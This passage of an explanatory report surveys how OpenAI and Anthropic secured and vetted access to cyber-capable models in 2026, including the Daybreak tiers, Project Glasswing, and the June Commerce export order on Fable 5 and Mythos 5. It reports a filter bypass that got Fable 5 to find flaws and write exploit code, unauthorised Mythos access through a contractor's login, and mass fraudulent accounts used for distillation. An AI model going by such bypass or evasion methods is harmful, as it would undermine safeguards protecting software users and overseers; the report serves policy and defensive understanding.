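The leading laboratories are well below these levels. On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security assessments placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*. Two people familiar with the matter gave the Financial Times the ratings. Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security, told the paper that neither was fully at level 3.

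The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026) notes that Anthropic's August risk report had already described the company's security as insufficient against advanced state-backed hackers and sophisticated insiders, and maintained that no leading developer had reached the required level. Anthropic told the Financial Times that countering such attackers needed more investment and cooperation with government, while OpenAI pointed to its multiple layers of protection, according to ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026).

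Higher security levels would slow the companies down. Rosen said they would have to isolate their systems from outside networks and restrict employees' access, which makes research harder. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, thinks the government should require the laboratories to do more.

RAND has since published plans for security levels 3 and 5. *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) lists 262 specific controls for reaching level 3, which a company could introduce in six to twelve months. *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes a level 5 building for running finished models and concludes that proven technology is enough to build one today. It would have limited outside connections, software that rarely changes and strict limits on who may enter. RAND recommends such buildings for national security and emergency services, but accepts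 that these restrictions make them unsuitable for most other uses.

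## How OpenAI and Anthropic vet their users

Enclaves protect model weights from theft, but most people who want to misuse a model don't need its weights, because they can open an account and send requests like any other customer. OpenAI and Anthropic therefore vet the users of their most capable models, especially models that are good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. OpenAI takes applications and checks them against set criteria, while Anthropic offers its strongest models only to organisations it has selected.

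### From Verified Organization to Daybreak

OpenAI began in April 2025 with Verified Organization, an ID check that unlocked its advanced models for API customers. According to Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (2025), someone from the organisation had to present a government ID from a country where OpenAI offers its API. Each ID could verify only one organisation every 90 days, so a banned customer could not immediately use the same ID to return under a new company name.

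The analyst Avivah Litan pointed out in IT Brew's *OpenAI's API verification for orgs a first step, say analysts* (2025) that OpenAI verified the organisation and not each user. A company with one verified director could give 500 employees access without OpenAI learning their names.

The current rules in OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* are stricter. A person can verify only one account or organisation, with no mention of being able to verify another after 90 days. OpenAI may also ask for a company's tax or registration number and proof that the applicant can act for the company, and may check these against official records.

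Trusted Access for Cyber followed in February 2026, alongside a coding model called GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) notes that a request to find vulnerabilities in code may come from a programmer who plans to fix them or a criminal who plans to use them, and the wording can be identical. OpenAI's automatic filters were blocking legitimate security work as well as attacks. Under the new programme, people who proved their identity would get fewer refusals.

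OpenAI did not expect many people to need its vetting programme. Its *Cyber Safety* page gave the goal as "very few users" and described a plan to check individual requests instead of whole accounts in most cases. But the programme grew as the models became more capable. In April OpenAI announced an expansion to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, and by September it had approved 2,000 organisations and workspaces.

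In August OpenAI divided the programme, by then part of a security product called Daybreak, into Blue and Red tiers. By the end of November, OpenAI's rules were as follows:

| Tier | Who can have it | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Anyone with an account | Nothing; the usual safeguards apply |
| Daybreak Blue | Verified adults and approved organisations | Fewer refusals on some models, such as GPT-6 Sol, but generally not on the newest |
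| Daybreak Red | Approved organisations, with a few individual exceptions | Fewer refusals on the newest general models, and access to GPT-5.6-Cyber, a specialised security model |
| Red with separate approval | Selected Red organisations | Access to GPT-6 Cyber |

Red allows much more than Blue does. A request can fail because a separate filter blocks it or because the model was trained to refuse it. Blue relaxes the filter, while Red also provides models trained to refuse less. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports an internal test of advanced requests, such as bypassing a login system. GPT-5.6 Sol, the general model, completed 1.5 percent of them with standard access and 2.0 percent with Blue, while GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0 percent.

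For requests of this kind, then, Red approval makes a very large difference, while passing the Blue check makes almost none. The test does not cover the more routine work for which OpenAI recommends Blue, such as analysing malware or checking that a repair works. Still, the results suggest that OpenAI should put most of its vetting effort into Red, and the company seems to have moved that way. In August it announced that approved individuals could have access to both tiers, but by November individuals could no longer apply for Red.

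Approving a user does not establish whether that user may attack a particular computer. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes a user asking a model to try out an attack on a named website. GPT-5.5 declined even with trusted access, while GPT-5.5-Cyber broke into the test server. The published request does not show that the user owned the site. OpenAI requires members to promise that they will test only systems they own or have permission to test, and it monitors their use, but it may discover a violation only after the attack.

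### Who opened the account and who is using it

OpenAI combines identity proofing with login security that protects the account afterwards, as Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* explains.

OpenAI verifies applicants' identities through Persona, a company that checks identity documents. Individual applicants show a government ID, go through know-your-customer checks, and may have to provide a selfie to compare with the ID photo. OpenAI also considers signals such as the health of the applicant's device. It then decides whether to grant access, and can refuse an applicant whose ID is genuine.

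Suppose a security consultant passes these checks and later types her password into a fake login page. The thief now has a verified account. The checks may even help him, because OpenAI's filters are more lenient towards her account than towards a new one.

A passkey prevents this theft. It replaces the password with a secret cryptographic key, which signs a new challenge from the website at each login. The consultant's browser will use the passkey only at OpenAI's real address, so a fake page receives nothing the thief can reuse.

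OpenAI tightened its login requirements over the year. In April, OpenAI's *Introducing Advanced Account Security* (2026) announced that from 1 June individual members using the most permissive models would need a login setting that disabled passwords and account recovery by email or text message. This setting accepted passkeys stored in software. In July, OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) required individual members to use hardware-backed passkeys by 1 September or return to default access. OpenAI's troubleshooting page later extended the deadline to 1 October for existing members.

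The passkey must be on a physical security key. One saved on a phone or computer, or in a password manager, does not count because software may be able to copy it. When a member registers the key, it sends OpenAI a signed report of its model, so OpenAI can reject key models that do not keep the secret inside the device. The report is a small-scale version of the attestation that enclaves use.

Under this protection, a member who loses the key can use a second sign-in method or a saved recovery key, which involves a 48-hour wait. OpenAI's support staff cannot bypass the process, and someone who loses every sign-in method and recovery key may lose the account permanently.

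A security key also cannot stop malicious software from taking over a session after login. Forrester's *OpenAI Makes Hardware Passkeys Mandatory For Its Highest-End Cyber Model* describes a further problem with programs that use the API. Companies could not automate their work if someone had to touch a security key for every request, but if only the first request requires it, a thief can steal the credential the program uses afterwards. OpenAI partly solves this for GPT-6 Cyber by accepting requests only from approved internet addresses, so a stolen API key is not enough by itself.

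OpenAI treats organisations differently. In May it announced that, instead of enrolling each employee in its protected login, they could state that their own sign-in systems resist phishing. An administrator at the organisation then chooses which staff get access. The employer is better placed than OpenAI to know its staff, but OpenAI therefore depends on the employer's checks in Red, the tier where a mistake could do the most harm.

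OpenAI acknowledged in April, in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), that it may know even less when customers reach its models through another company. Members are not allowed to resell Daybreak access or build it into products for their own customers. But OpenAI offers Daybreak models through Amazon Bedrock, and its partners sell more than 35 products and services that use them.

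### Project Glasswing

Anthropic took a narrower approach in April 2026, when it offered Claude Mythos Preview to a group of organisations under the name Project Glasswing instead of releasing it to the public. The model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic expected other developers to build similarly capable models before long and wanted to give defenders a head start.

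*Project Glasswing* lists Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, which supports widely used open-source software, among Anthropic's launch partners. More than 40 other organisations also received access. Anthropic chose partners mainly for the software and infrastructure they maintain. This makes sense because when Apple repairs a flaw in its operating system, everyone who installs the update benefits, including people who will never use Mythos.

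According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the first 50 or so partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws by June. Anthropic then invited about 150 more organisations, each of which had to meet its security requirements. Its *Claude Mythos 5.2* page shows that Anthropic also limited later versions to vetted organisations. After a suspension in June, Mythos 5 returned only to US organisations with the government's approval.

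About 200 organisations were in or joining Anthropic's Glasswing in June. OpenAI had approved about ten times as many by September, although many of them may have had only Blue. CyberScoop's *Daybreak is OpenAI's answer to the AI arms race in cybersecurity* described OpenAI's programme as more open but still carefully gated. A week after Glasswing began, OpenAI presented the difference as a matter of principle, arguing that no company should centrally decide "who gets to defend themselves" and that identity checks and other objective criteria were fairer than manual decisions.

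OpenAI follows that principle only in part. An ID check is objective, but approval for Red also depends on how OpenAI judges the applicant's intended use and ability to strengthen cybersecurity more widely. This is close to the judgement Anthropic makes when it selects a partner. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, found OpenAI's April announcement hard to follow, which is a problem for a system that relies on people applying.

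### Unauthorised access to Mythos

In April 2026 Bloomberg reported that a small group from a private online forum had been using Mythos Preview since the day Anthropic announced it. Anthropic had limited the model to a short list of partners, which should be easier to supervise than thousands of accounts. One member of the group worked for an Anthropic contractor and had access to the contractor's systems. The group guessed the model's online address from the way Anthropic had named earlier models. Its members told Bloomberg that they wanted to try new models and had not used Mythos for cyberattacks.

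Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through a supplier's environment and had no evidence that the activity had reached its own systems.

If Bloomberg's account is right, authorization failed even though authentication worked. The contractor's employee had a genuine login, but it was issued for other work and should not have opened Mythos. A hard-to-guess address is a weak substitute for a list of permitted users, because anyone who learns the address can get in.

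Anthropic's first statement announced an investigation but no specific fix. The June security requirements for new partners could reduce the risk of a leak from a partner, but the forum group gained access through a contractor. To prevent that kind of access, Anthropic would have to check each user's permission for each model, including on suppliers' systems. The number of approved organisations is also a poor guide to how many people can use a model, since each may have thousands of employees and contractors.

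### The ownership rule and 24,000 fraudulent accounts

Anthropic does not offer Claude in China, Russia and some other countries. Until September 2025, a Chinese company could get around this by signing up through a subsidiary in a supported country. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) bars companies, wherever they are located, that are controlled from an unsupported region, including any company more than 50 percent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered there.

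Anthropic therefore bars a London start-up if a majority Chinese-owned holding company owns all of it. A 45 percent Chinese stake is below the percentage limit, but Anthropic could still refuse the start-up if that stake gave the shareholder control.

Anthropic can apply the rule only where it knows who owns a company. Its *Identity verification on Claude* page asks organisations for a legal name, an address, a registration number and the ID of the person applying. These details help Anthropic find the company in an official register, but registers do not always show who ultimately owns a company. Anthropic also asks for verification only in "a few use cases", so many customers never go through it.

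In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of avoiding its restrictions by using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). Their purpose was distillation, or training one model on another's answers, which Shevlane's modification and reproduction controls are meant to prevent. Anthropic attributed more than 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek.

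Sixteen million exchanges across 24,000 accounts is an average of about 670 each. An office worker who asks Claude 20 questions a day would reach that number in seven weeks. Usage must have varied between accounts, but the average shows why a limit on each account would not have been enough. A limit low enough to stop a typical fraudulent account would also stop many paying customers. Anthropic therefore has to look for patterns across accounts, just as someone has to add up the bills from three cloud providers to notice a large training run split among them.

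An ID check at sign-up would have made the distillation operation harder. Under OpenAI's rule of one account or organisation per person, 24,000 verified accounts would require 24,000 people with suitable documents. But Anthropic would have had to check ordinary customers too, since distillation requires many ordinary answers, not special cyber access. Even with those checks, a verified person could be working for a barred company.

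### Who gets left out

Independent security researchers are the most obviously excluded. They can apply for Daybreak Blue but not Red, and Anthropic offers Mythos only to organisations. A researcher working alone can find flaws that large companies miss, but has no employer to vouch for the work.

Other users fail verification because OpenAI and Anthropic both reject expired documents, photocopies and digital driving licences. Under OpenAI's one-verification rule, someone who runs two small companies can personally verify only one of them. Daybreak isn't available in every region, and individual members need a paid plan. According to Forrester, security keys cost money to buy and replace, may be unavailable in some countries, and can be awkward for people with limited dexterity or vision.

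Complaints on OpenAI's community forum show how verification can go wrong. In *Issue with ID/Passport Verification for TAC*, a user in Saudi Arabia, where OpenAI supports its API, reports about ten failed attempts with an ID card and a passport. *Trusted Access for Cyber Failed Verification after Persona verification* describes a user who had been a member since April but could not use the protected login with a work email address. OpenAI's support staff advised the user to open a personal account, which was refused after the user passed Persona's check. In *ID Verified, Then Locked Out by OpenAI*, a developer complains of being turned away without a reason after a successful ID check.

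These individual accounts don't show how common such refusals are. OpenAI has admitted that it mistakenly removed some Blue members' access because of a technical fault in its verification process. They had to apply again, with no guarantee of approval.

Errors are harder to correct when applicants are not told why they were rejected. OpenAI does not give details of its decisions, and its support staff cannot override them. This secrecy may make the checks harder to cheat, but it also keeps an honest applicant whose passport was misread from learning what to fix. Anthropic at least invites people who have run out of attempts to contact its staff, and it has an appeal form for banned accounts.

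OpenAI has done a lot to address the complaint about cost. Members can buy security keys from Yubico at a discount, or use other keys that meet OpenAI's requirements. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) committed $1 billion to subsidised access, training and technical help, which the company wants recipients to use within six months. OpenAI will favour groups such as water utilities, local governments, community banks and open-source maintainers, starting in the United States. This should help small organisations that can pass the checks but cannot afford the service, though it does much less for researchers who cannot apply for Red or people whose documents OpenAI will not accept.

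Glasswing can protect people who have no access to Mythos, because its partners repair widely used software and Anthropic has promised to share what it learns. This helps a small firm that depends on Windows or Linux, but no partner is likely to examine software that the firm wrote for itself.

OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* page states that the vetting measures are "not expected to prevent all potential misuse" and work together with its other safeguards. A spy with a real job at a security company could pass, for example. But vetting makes it easier to trace misuse to a person and to keep that person from returning. These benefits seem worth the exclusions for Red and Mythos, which have unusually dangerous abilities. Vetting is harder to justify for ordinary models, where it inconveniences many more people and prevents less harm.

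### Anthropic's pause on general release

A company that releases a model to everyone cannot make it safe by vetting users, so it has to rely on filters to recognise harmful requests. OpenAI reported in July that its safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol blocked roughly ten times as much potentially harmful cyber activity as those for earlier models, but acknowledged that they also interfered with harmless work.

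On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had paused general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. The pause does not cover models already on sale. If Anthropic continues to give new models to selected partners, the gap between what those partners and the public can use will grow until the filters are ready.

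## The June 2026 order barring foreign nationals from two Claude models

OpenAI and Anthropic wrote the vetting rules for their own models, but in June 2026 the US government imposed its own rule on two Anthropic models three days after their release.

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, as Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains. Fable 5 was for the general public and had filters that blocked most cybersecurity requests. Mythos 5 had fewer filters and was available only to partners in Project Glasswing. On 12 June the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving foreigners access to either model without a licence, and Anthropic switched both off for everyone, including Americans. According to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026), the United States had never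 before used export controls to take a commercial AI product, as opposed to hardware, off the market.

### The events of 12 June

The order began with a warning from Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power. Amazon researchers had found a way to prompt Fable 5 past its filters and get it to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. The Decoder's *Amazon and five other companies reportedly triggered the government crackdown* reports that at least five other companies also contacted senior officials on the Thursday evening and Friday morning.

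Officials spent much of Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily, but the two sides describe the talks differently. An Anthropic source quoted in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) said that the government called at 1 pm, gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down and would not explain the threat. The Decoder instead reports that the 90 minutes began when the written order arrived. A senior White House official told Politico that officials had turned to export controls only "after begging them for hours to work with us", according to IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*.

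The letter, signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm, and users had lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 pm. Its main sentence, quoted in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), required Anthropic to apply for an individual licence before exporting either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". The letter threatened criminal and civil penalties and gave no reason for the restriction.

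Strictly speaking, the order imposed a licence requirement, not a ban. But Anthropic could not have obtained a licence that evening, and an individual licence probably could not have covered the hundreds of millions of people who Anthropic said had access to Fable 5.

### Who counted as foreign

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same night, described the order as covering "any foreign national", including Anthropic's own foreign national employees. Many news reports repeated the phrase, which suggests that the order barred anyone without US citizenship.

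The order did not cover lawful permanent residents (green card holders), because the letter used the legal term "foreign person", which excludes them as well as citizens. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* both read the term this way. The definition in the export regulations also excludes refugees and people granted asylum, but it includes people living in the country on student or work visas.

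In another respect the letter went further than Anthropic's summary. The words "any destination worldwide" appear to require a licence for serving an American who is abroad. Anthropic would therefore have needed to know each user's location, citizenship and immigration status. Checking only one or two of these would have produced mistakes:

| User | Licence needed? | Result of a passport check | Result of a location check |
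|---|---|---|---|
| US citizen in Chicago | No | Allow | Allow |
| Indian citizen in Chicago with a green card | No | Block (wrong) | Allow |
| Indian citizen in Chicago on a student visa | Yes | Block | Allow (wrong) |
| US citizen in Berlin | Yes, on the letter's wording | Allow (wrong) | Block |

A company that used both checks, and admitted only people who passed both, would still have turned away the green-card holder.

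### Why Anthropic switched the models off for everyone

In its first statement, Anthropic said only that it had to disable the models for all customers "to ensure compliance". On 30 June it said this was because the order had taken effect immediately and the company "had no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time".

This is easy to believe, because the email address, payment details and approximate location that a provider typically has for a user do not establish citizenship. Anthropic asked only some users for identity documents, and an American driving licence would not have proved citizenship, since foreigners can hold one too.

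The order was harder to apply to people who used the models through other companies' software than to individual account holders. Anthropic's statements do not discuss such use, but the law firm Greenberg Traurig does in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. Businesses had connected the models to internal tools, sales platforms and automated agents. Some of these tools adopt the newest model automatically, so a company could have been using Fable 5 without choosing it. Customers could also reach Fable 5 through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services.

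Suppose a software company in Denver has an agent that collects bug reports from staff and sends them to Fable 5. An American engineer set it up, and the company pays with an American credit card. An employee in Toronto submits a bug report and receives the answer. Anthropic sees a request from Denver. The company knows that the employee is Canadian and could include this with the request, but only if every program in between passed it along.

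Anthropic had less drastic options. It could have blocked connections from abroad and asked American customers to declare their status, or kept the models available to employers that promised to exclude foreign staff. Either would have taken time to set up, and some users would have lied. US export law allows civil penalties even against a company that did not know it was breaking the rules, so Anthropic could have been penalized for any false declaration. Switching everything off was cautious, and reasonable for a company that received the order on a Friday evening.

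The Next Web reports that the shutdown also cut off the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models for safety, while it was evaluating the models.

### How serious was the bypass?

David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, gave the fullest public account of the government's reasons. According to Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026), he said a highly credible partner of both Anthropic and the government had found the bypass, officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix it or withdraw the model, and Amodei had refused. Rozenshtein quotes Sacks's claim that the bypass allowed the "operability of a cyber weapon".

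Officials had some reason to act quickly. The warning came from one of Anthropic's own investors, which had little to gain from a false alarm. Disabling a hosted model is also reversible, unlike a successful attack on a hospital or power grid. Anthropic itself had kept the earlier Mythos Preview from the public because of its hacking abilities. Peter Girnus, a security researcher quoted in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026), thought a company that describes its product "as a munition in every press release" should expect a government to believe it.

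Anthropic replied that the finding was narrow. It said the vulnerabilities it saw in a demonstration were few, minor and already known, and that nobody had found a "universal" bypass, which would unlock a wide range of harmful abilities. It argued that no developer can prevent every small bypass, so applying this standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases.

Anthropic later tested other models on the examples in Amazon's report. Several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. All the models tested, even Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic had an interest in this result, but the claim is specific enough for others to check. Katie Moussouris, a security expert who reviewed Amazon's report at Anthropic's request, considered the government's response far out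 of proportion, according to The Decoder.

If the tests are right, Amazon had shown that Fable 5's filters could fail, but not that the failure gave attackers anything new. Officials might still have worried that a better bypass would follow, but that worry applies to every model with filters and would be an argument for improving the filters.

The order also fit the problem poorly. A bypass works for anyone who knows it, and the order left American criminals free to use Fable 5. Restricting foreigners makes more sense as a response to worries about China. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* points out that China might try to copy the model through distillation. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) adds that officials thought some partners with access to Mythos had close links to China,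 and reportedly had a South Korean telecommunications company in mind. But restricting Mythos 5 to approved partners would have addressed the concern about that company without limiting access to Fable 5.

### The security experts' letter

On 14 June a group of security specialists led by Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, wrote to Lutnick and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, asking them to withdraw the order. The letter had more than 40 signatures that evening, including those of executives at Adobe, Zoom and Sophos, according to Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026). Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reports that it had nearly 150 two days later.

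The signatories argued that the bypass only allowed Fable 5 to review code for security flaws, which defenders do every day. Stamos told Axios that the government seemed alarmed by Fable 5's ability to write a "proof of concept", a demonstration that a flaw is real. Attackers can build on it, but defenders need it to understand what to repair. He said that only the Mythos models could turn a proof of concept into a complete automated attack.

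The letter's claim that the order took the best models away from defenders is hard to reconcile with its claim, quoted in SC Media's *100 plus cyber leaders, experts urge feds not to block Fable access*, that models of this class are "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws. If other models are nearly as good, the order did little for security, but defenders also lost less by it. Anthropic contradicts the second claim for Mythos 5, which it describes as better at this work than any other model. The letter is therefore more convincing about Fable 5, whose filters already blocked most of what made Mythos 5 special.

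Some observers suspected that the government was punishing Anthropic. Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had designated the company a supply-chain risk after it refused to let the military use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Sacks denied any connection, but Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the June order. Courts have since disagreed about the Pentagon's measures, in cases that did not concern the export order. *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (Huamani, 2026) reports that a federal judge in California found in August that the government had acted to make an example of a critic. *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD* (Law360) reports that a divided appeals court in Washington later sided with the Pentagon in a separate case.

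### How Commerce lifted the order

Anthropic sent technical staff to Washington, and on 26 June Lutnick wrote a second letter. It ended the Mythos 5 licence requirement for a list of organisations and their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's own foreign employees. Semafor puts the number of organisations at more than 100, all in the United States. Lutnick cited "significant progress" and reserved the right to change the list at any time, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

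This list meant that Anthropic no longer had to find out users' nationalities, only whether they worked for a listed organisation, which it could check through the organisation's account. Commerce seems to have accepted the risk of foreign engineers using the models at approved companies, although two weeks earlier it had treated every foreigner as an unacceptable risk.

The letter did not mention Fable 5, so for the next four days a French engineer at an approved company could legally use Mythos 5, while Fable 5, the same model with stronger safeguards, still needed a licence. On the day of the letter, OpenAI limited its new model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of partners at the government's request.

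Commerce lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) lists three commitments by Anthropic that Lutnick gave as the basis for his decision: to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick could reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments, according to a Reuters report by Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman.

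Anthropic also trained a new filter that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 percent of the time. It acknowledged that the new filter interrupts harmless programming work more often. When that happens, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. Researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both the old and the new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, found both extraordinarily strong. If so, one part of the government thought the original filters were very good while another was treating them as a national security problem.

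Of the commitments, only the new filter dealt with the flaw that Amazon reported. The promise about future models gave the government a say in releases that the original letter had not covered. Lutnick later wrote that Commerce had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5" (Gokkoyun, 2026), although no law required Anthropic to obtain approval before releasing a model.

### A licence requirement for one company

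Commerce issued the order through an "is informed" letter. Export rules are normally public and apply to everyone, but such a letter lets Commerce privately tell one company that it needs a licence for certain exports. The requirement applies at once, without public comment. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, Commerce has regularly used these letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers.

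Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the two legal powers that Lutnick cited. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that allows "is informed" letters when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence agencies in countries such as China and Russia.

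Mayer Brown, a law firm, accepts that a model with strong hacking abilities could interest those agencies. But the regulation concerns particular countries, and the letter also covered Canadians and Britons. Commerce could argue that only a worldwide rule would keep out Chinese intelligence officers, because they can open accounts from anywhere. The same reasoning would justify barring Americans, because an intelligence officer could also use an American's account.

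On 18 June, four members of the House, two from each party, sent Commerce twelve questions about the order. In their *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Rep. Liccardo's office, 2026), they asked whether Commerce had consulted other agencies and notified the public, as the Act requires before Commerce controls an emerging technology. They also asked whether other models had the same abilities, and what Anthropic would have to do to get the requirement lifted.

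Mayer Brown suggests that Commerce could take a more orderly approach by defining the abilities that concern it and publishing a temporary control on any model that has them. Competitors would then face the same rule, and developers could find out before a launch whether they needed a licence. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) makes the related complaint that the government had no standard way to assess a security concern and no proportionate remedy once it found one.

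### Is using a hosted model an export?

Under US law, a company can export controlled technology or source code without sending anything abroad. If it releases either one to a foreigner on American soil, the law counts that as an export to the country the foreigner comes from. This is called a "deemed export". For example, if an engineer in San Francisco shows a controlled chip design to a French colleague in the same office, the law treats the company as having exported the design to France.

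Users of Fable 5 never receive the model, only its answers. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, distinguishes three things that Commerce might have been trying to control:

| What Commerce controls | Who needs a licence to receive it | How well export law fits |
|---|---|---|
| The model weights | Foreign employees who can open the file | Well, because the weights are the technology itself |
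| Dangerous answers | Foreign users who receive them | Arguably, if an answer contains information needed to develop a controlled item |
| Any use of the running model | All foreign users | Doubtfully, because remote use of software has not traditionally counted as an export |

A control on the weights alone would not have affected ordinary users, but it would have shut out some of Anthropic's foreign researchers. Rozenshtein thought the company might need those researchers to fix the problem.

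A control on dangerous answers could apply to users, but the Harvard Law Review essay points out that Lutnick's letter named the two models rather than any type of answer, and did not identify the controlled items that their answers might help to develop. Rozenshtein thought Commerce would have to defend a ban on all use as a precaution, by arguing that Anthropic's filters could not be relied on to stop the dangerous answers. The legal question would then depend on the factual dispute over the bypass.

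The difficulty for a ban on all use is the word "release". Commerce explained in 2016 that technology is released when someone's access reveals it, and that potential access is not enough. A user who reads Fable 5's answers learns nothing directly about its weights or design. The regulations treat software similarly. Giving a foreigner in the United States a program's human-readable source code is a deemed export, but giving them the machine-readable version is not, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it.

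Commerce's best reply is probably that access can gradually reveal a model's abilities through distillation. But according to the Harvard essay, reconstructing source code is also possible, though laborious, and the regulations do not count that possibility as a release. Distillation also requires a very large number of answers, and a Canadian lawyer who asks Fable 5 to summarise a contract learns essentially nothing about how the model works. The risk of distillation might justify limiting how much any group of accounts can use, but it is a poor reason to bar all foreign nationals.

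Commerce's position also conflicts with its earlier advice to cloud companies, and the Remote Access Security Act would be largely unnecessary if Commerce already had this power.

The essay suggests that Anthropic could also claim an exemption for software that is already widely available to the public. This defence is hard to combine with the argument about release, because if letting people use Fable 5 does not release it to them, then Anthropic had not made the software itself available to the public either.

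### The Legion lawsuit

Anthropic obeyed the order and did not challenge it in court, but one of its customers, Legion LegalTech, sued the government in federal court in Washington on 23 June. Legion is a San Jose company that makes software for lawyers, and some of its programmers are Canadians working in Canada. According to Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models*, Legion called the harm "immediate, irreparable and existential" because competitors would gain ground that it could not recover. Its chief executive, Arthur Rothrock, also feared that the government would do the same to another developer, such as OpenAI.

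Legion asked the court to cancel the order and said it would seek an injunction to suspend it in the meantime. It argued that Commerce had exceeded its powers under the Export Control Reform Act and that Legion had a contractual right to use Fable 5, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026). It also argued that the model's answers were "informational materials", a category including books and films that Congress has protected from economic sanctions. This argument looks weaker, because the protection is in the emergency-powers law used to impose sanctions, and Lutnick had relied on a different statute.

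The claim of irreparable harm became much weaker when Fable 5 came back on 1 July. Legion then dropped the case voluntarily, Sawicki (2026) reported on 7 July in *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*. The court never decided whether Commerce may treat the use of a hosted model as an export.

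## Carrying a user's identity through layers of software

The June 2026 order required Anthropic to know its users' nationality, but for many users the only company that knew it was separated from Anthropic by other companies. The insurance employee's question passes from her employer's portal through a software vendor's assistant and a cloud reseller to the model's servers. The reseller recognises the vendor by its API key. If the vendor's customers have 3,000 employees between them, all their requests arrive with the same key, so the reseller cannot tell from the key which person sent each one.

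Open standards could carry the missing information. A server can use workload identity to identify the program calling it, and identity propagation to identify the user the program is acting for.

### How a program proves what it is

Programs have traditionally identified themselves with a password or key that an engineer saves in a file. Anyone who copies the file can use the password or key until someone changes it. SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone), an open standard, replaces the saved password or key with a certificate that the program obtains when it needs one.

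A SPIFFE identifier looks like a web address, for example `spiffe://lab.example/production/model-server`. Here `lab.example` names the trust domain, a group of systems that rely on the same authority to issue identities. The administrator chooses the path after it. The authority puts the identifier in a signed document, usually a certificate that also contains a public key, and the program it identifies keeps the matching private key.

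SPIRE, a reference implementation of the standard, has a central server and a helper program on each machine. SPIFFE's *SPIRE Concepts* describes how they issue a certificate:

1. The helper proves which machine it is on. In Amazon's cloud, it presents an identity document that Amazon issued to that machine, and the SPIRE server asks Amazon whether the document is valid.
2. The server gives the helper a list of the identities that programs on that machine may have, with conditions for each.
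3. A program asks the helper for its identity. It doesn't need a password.
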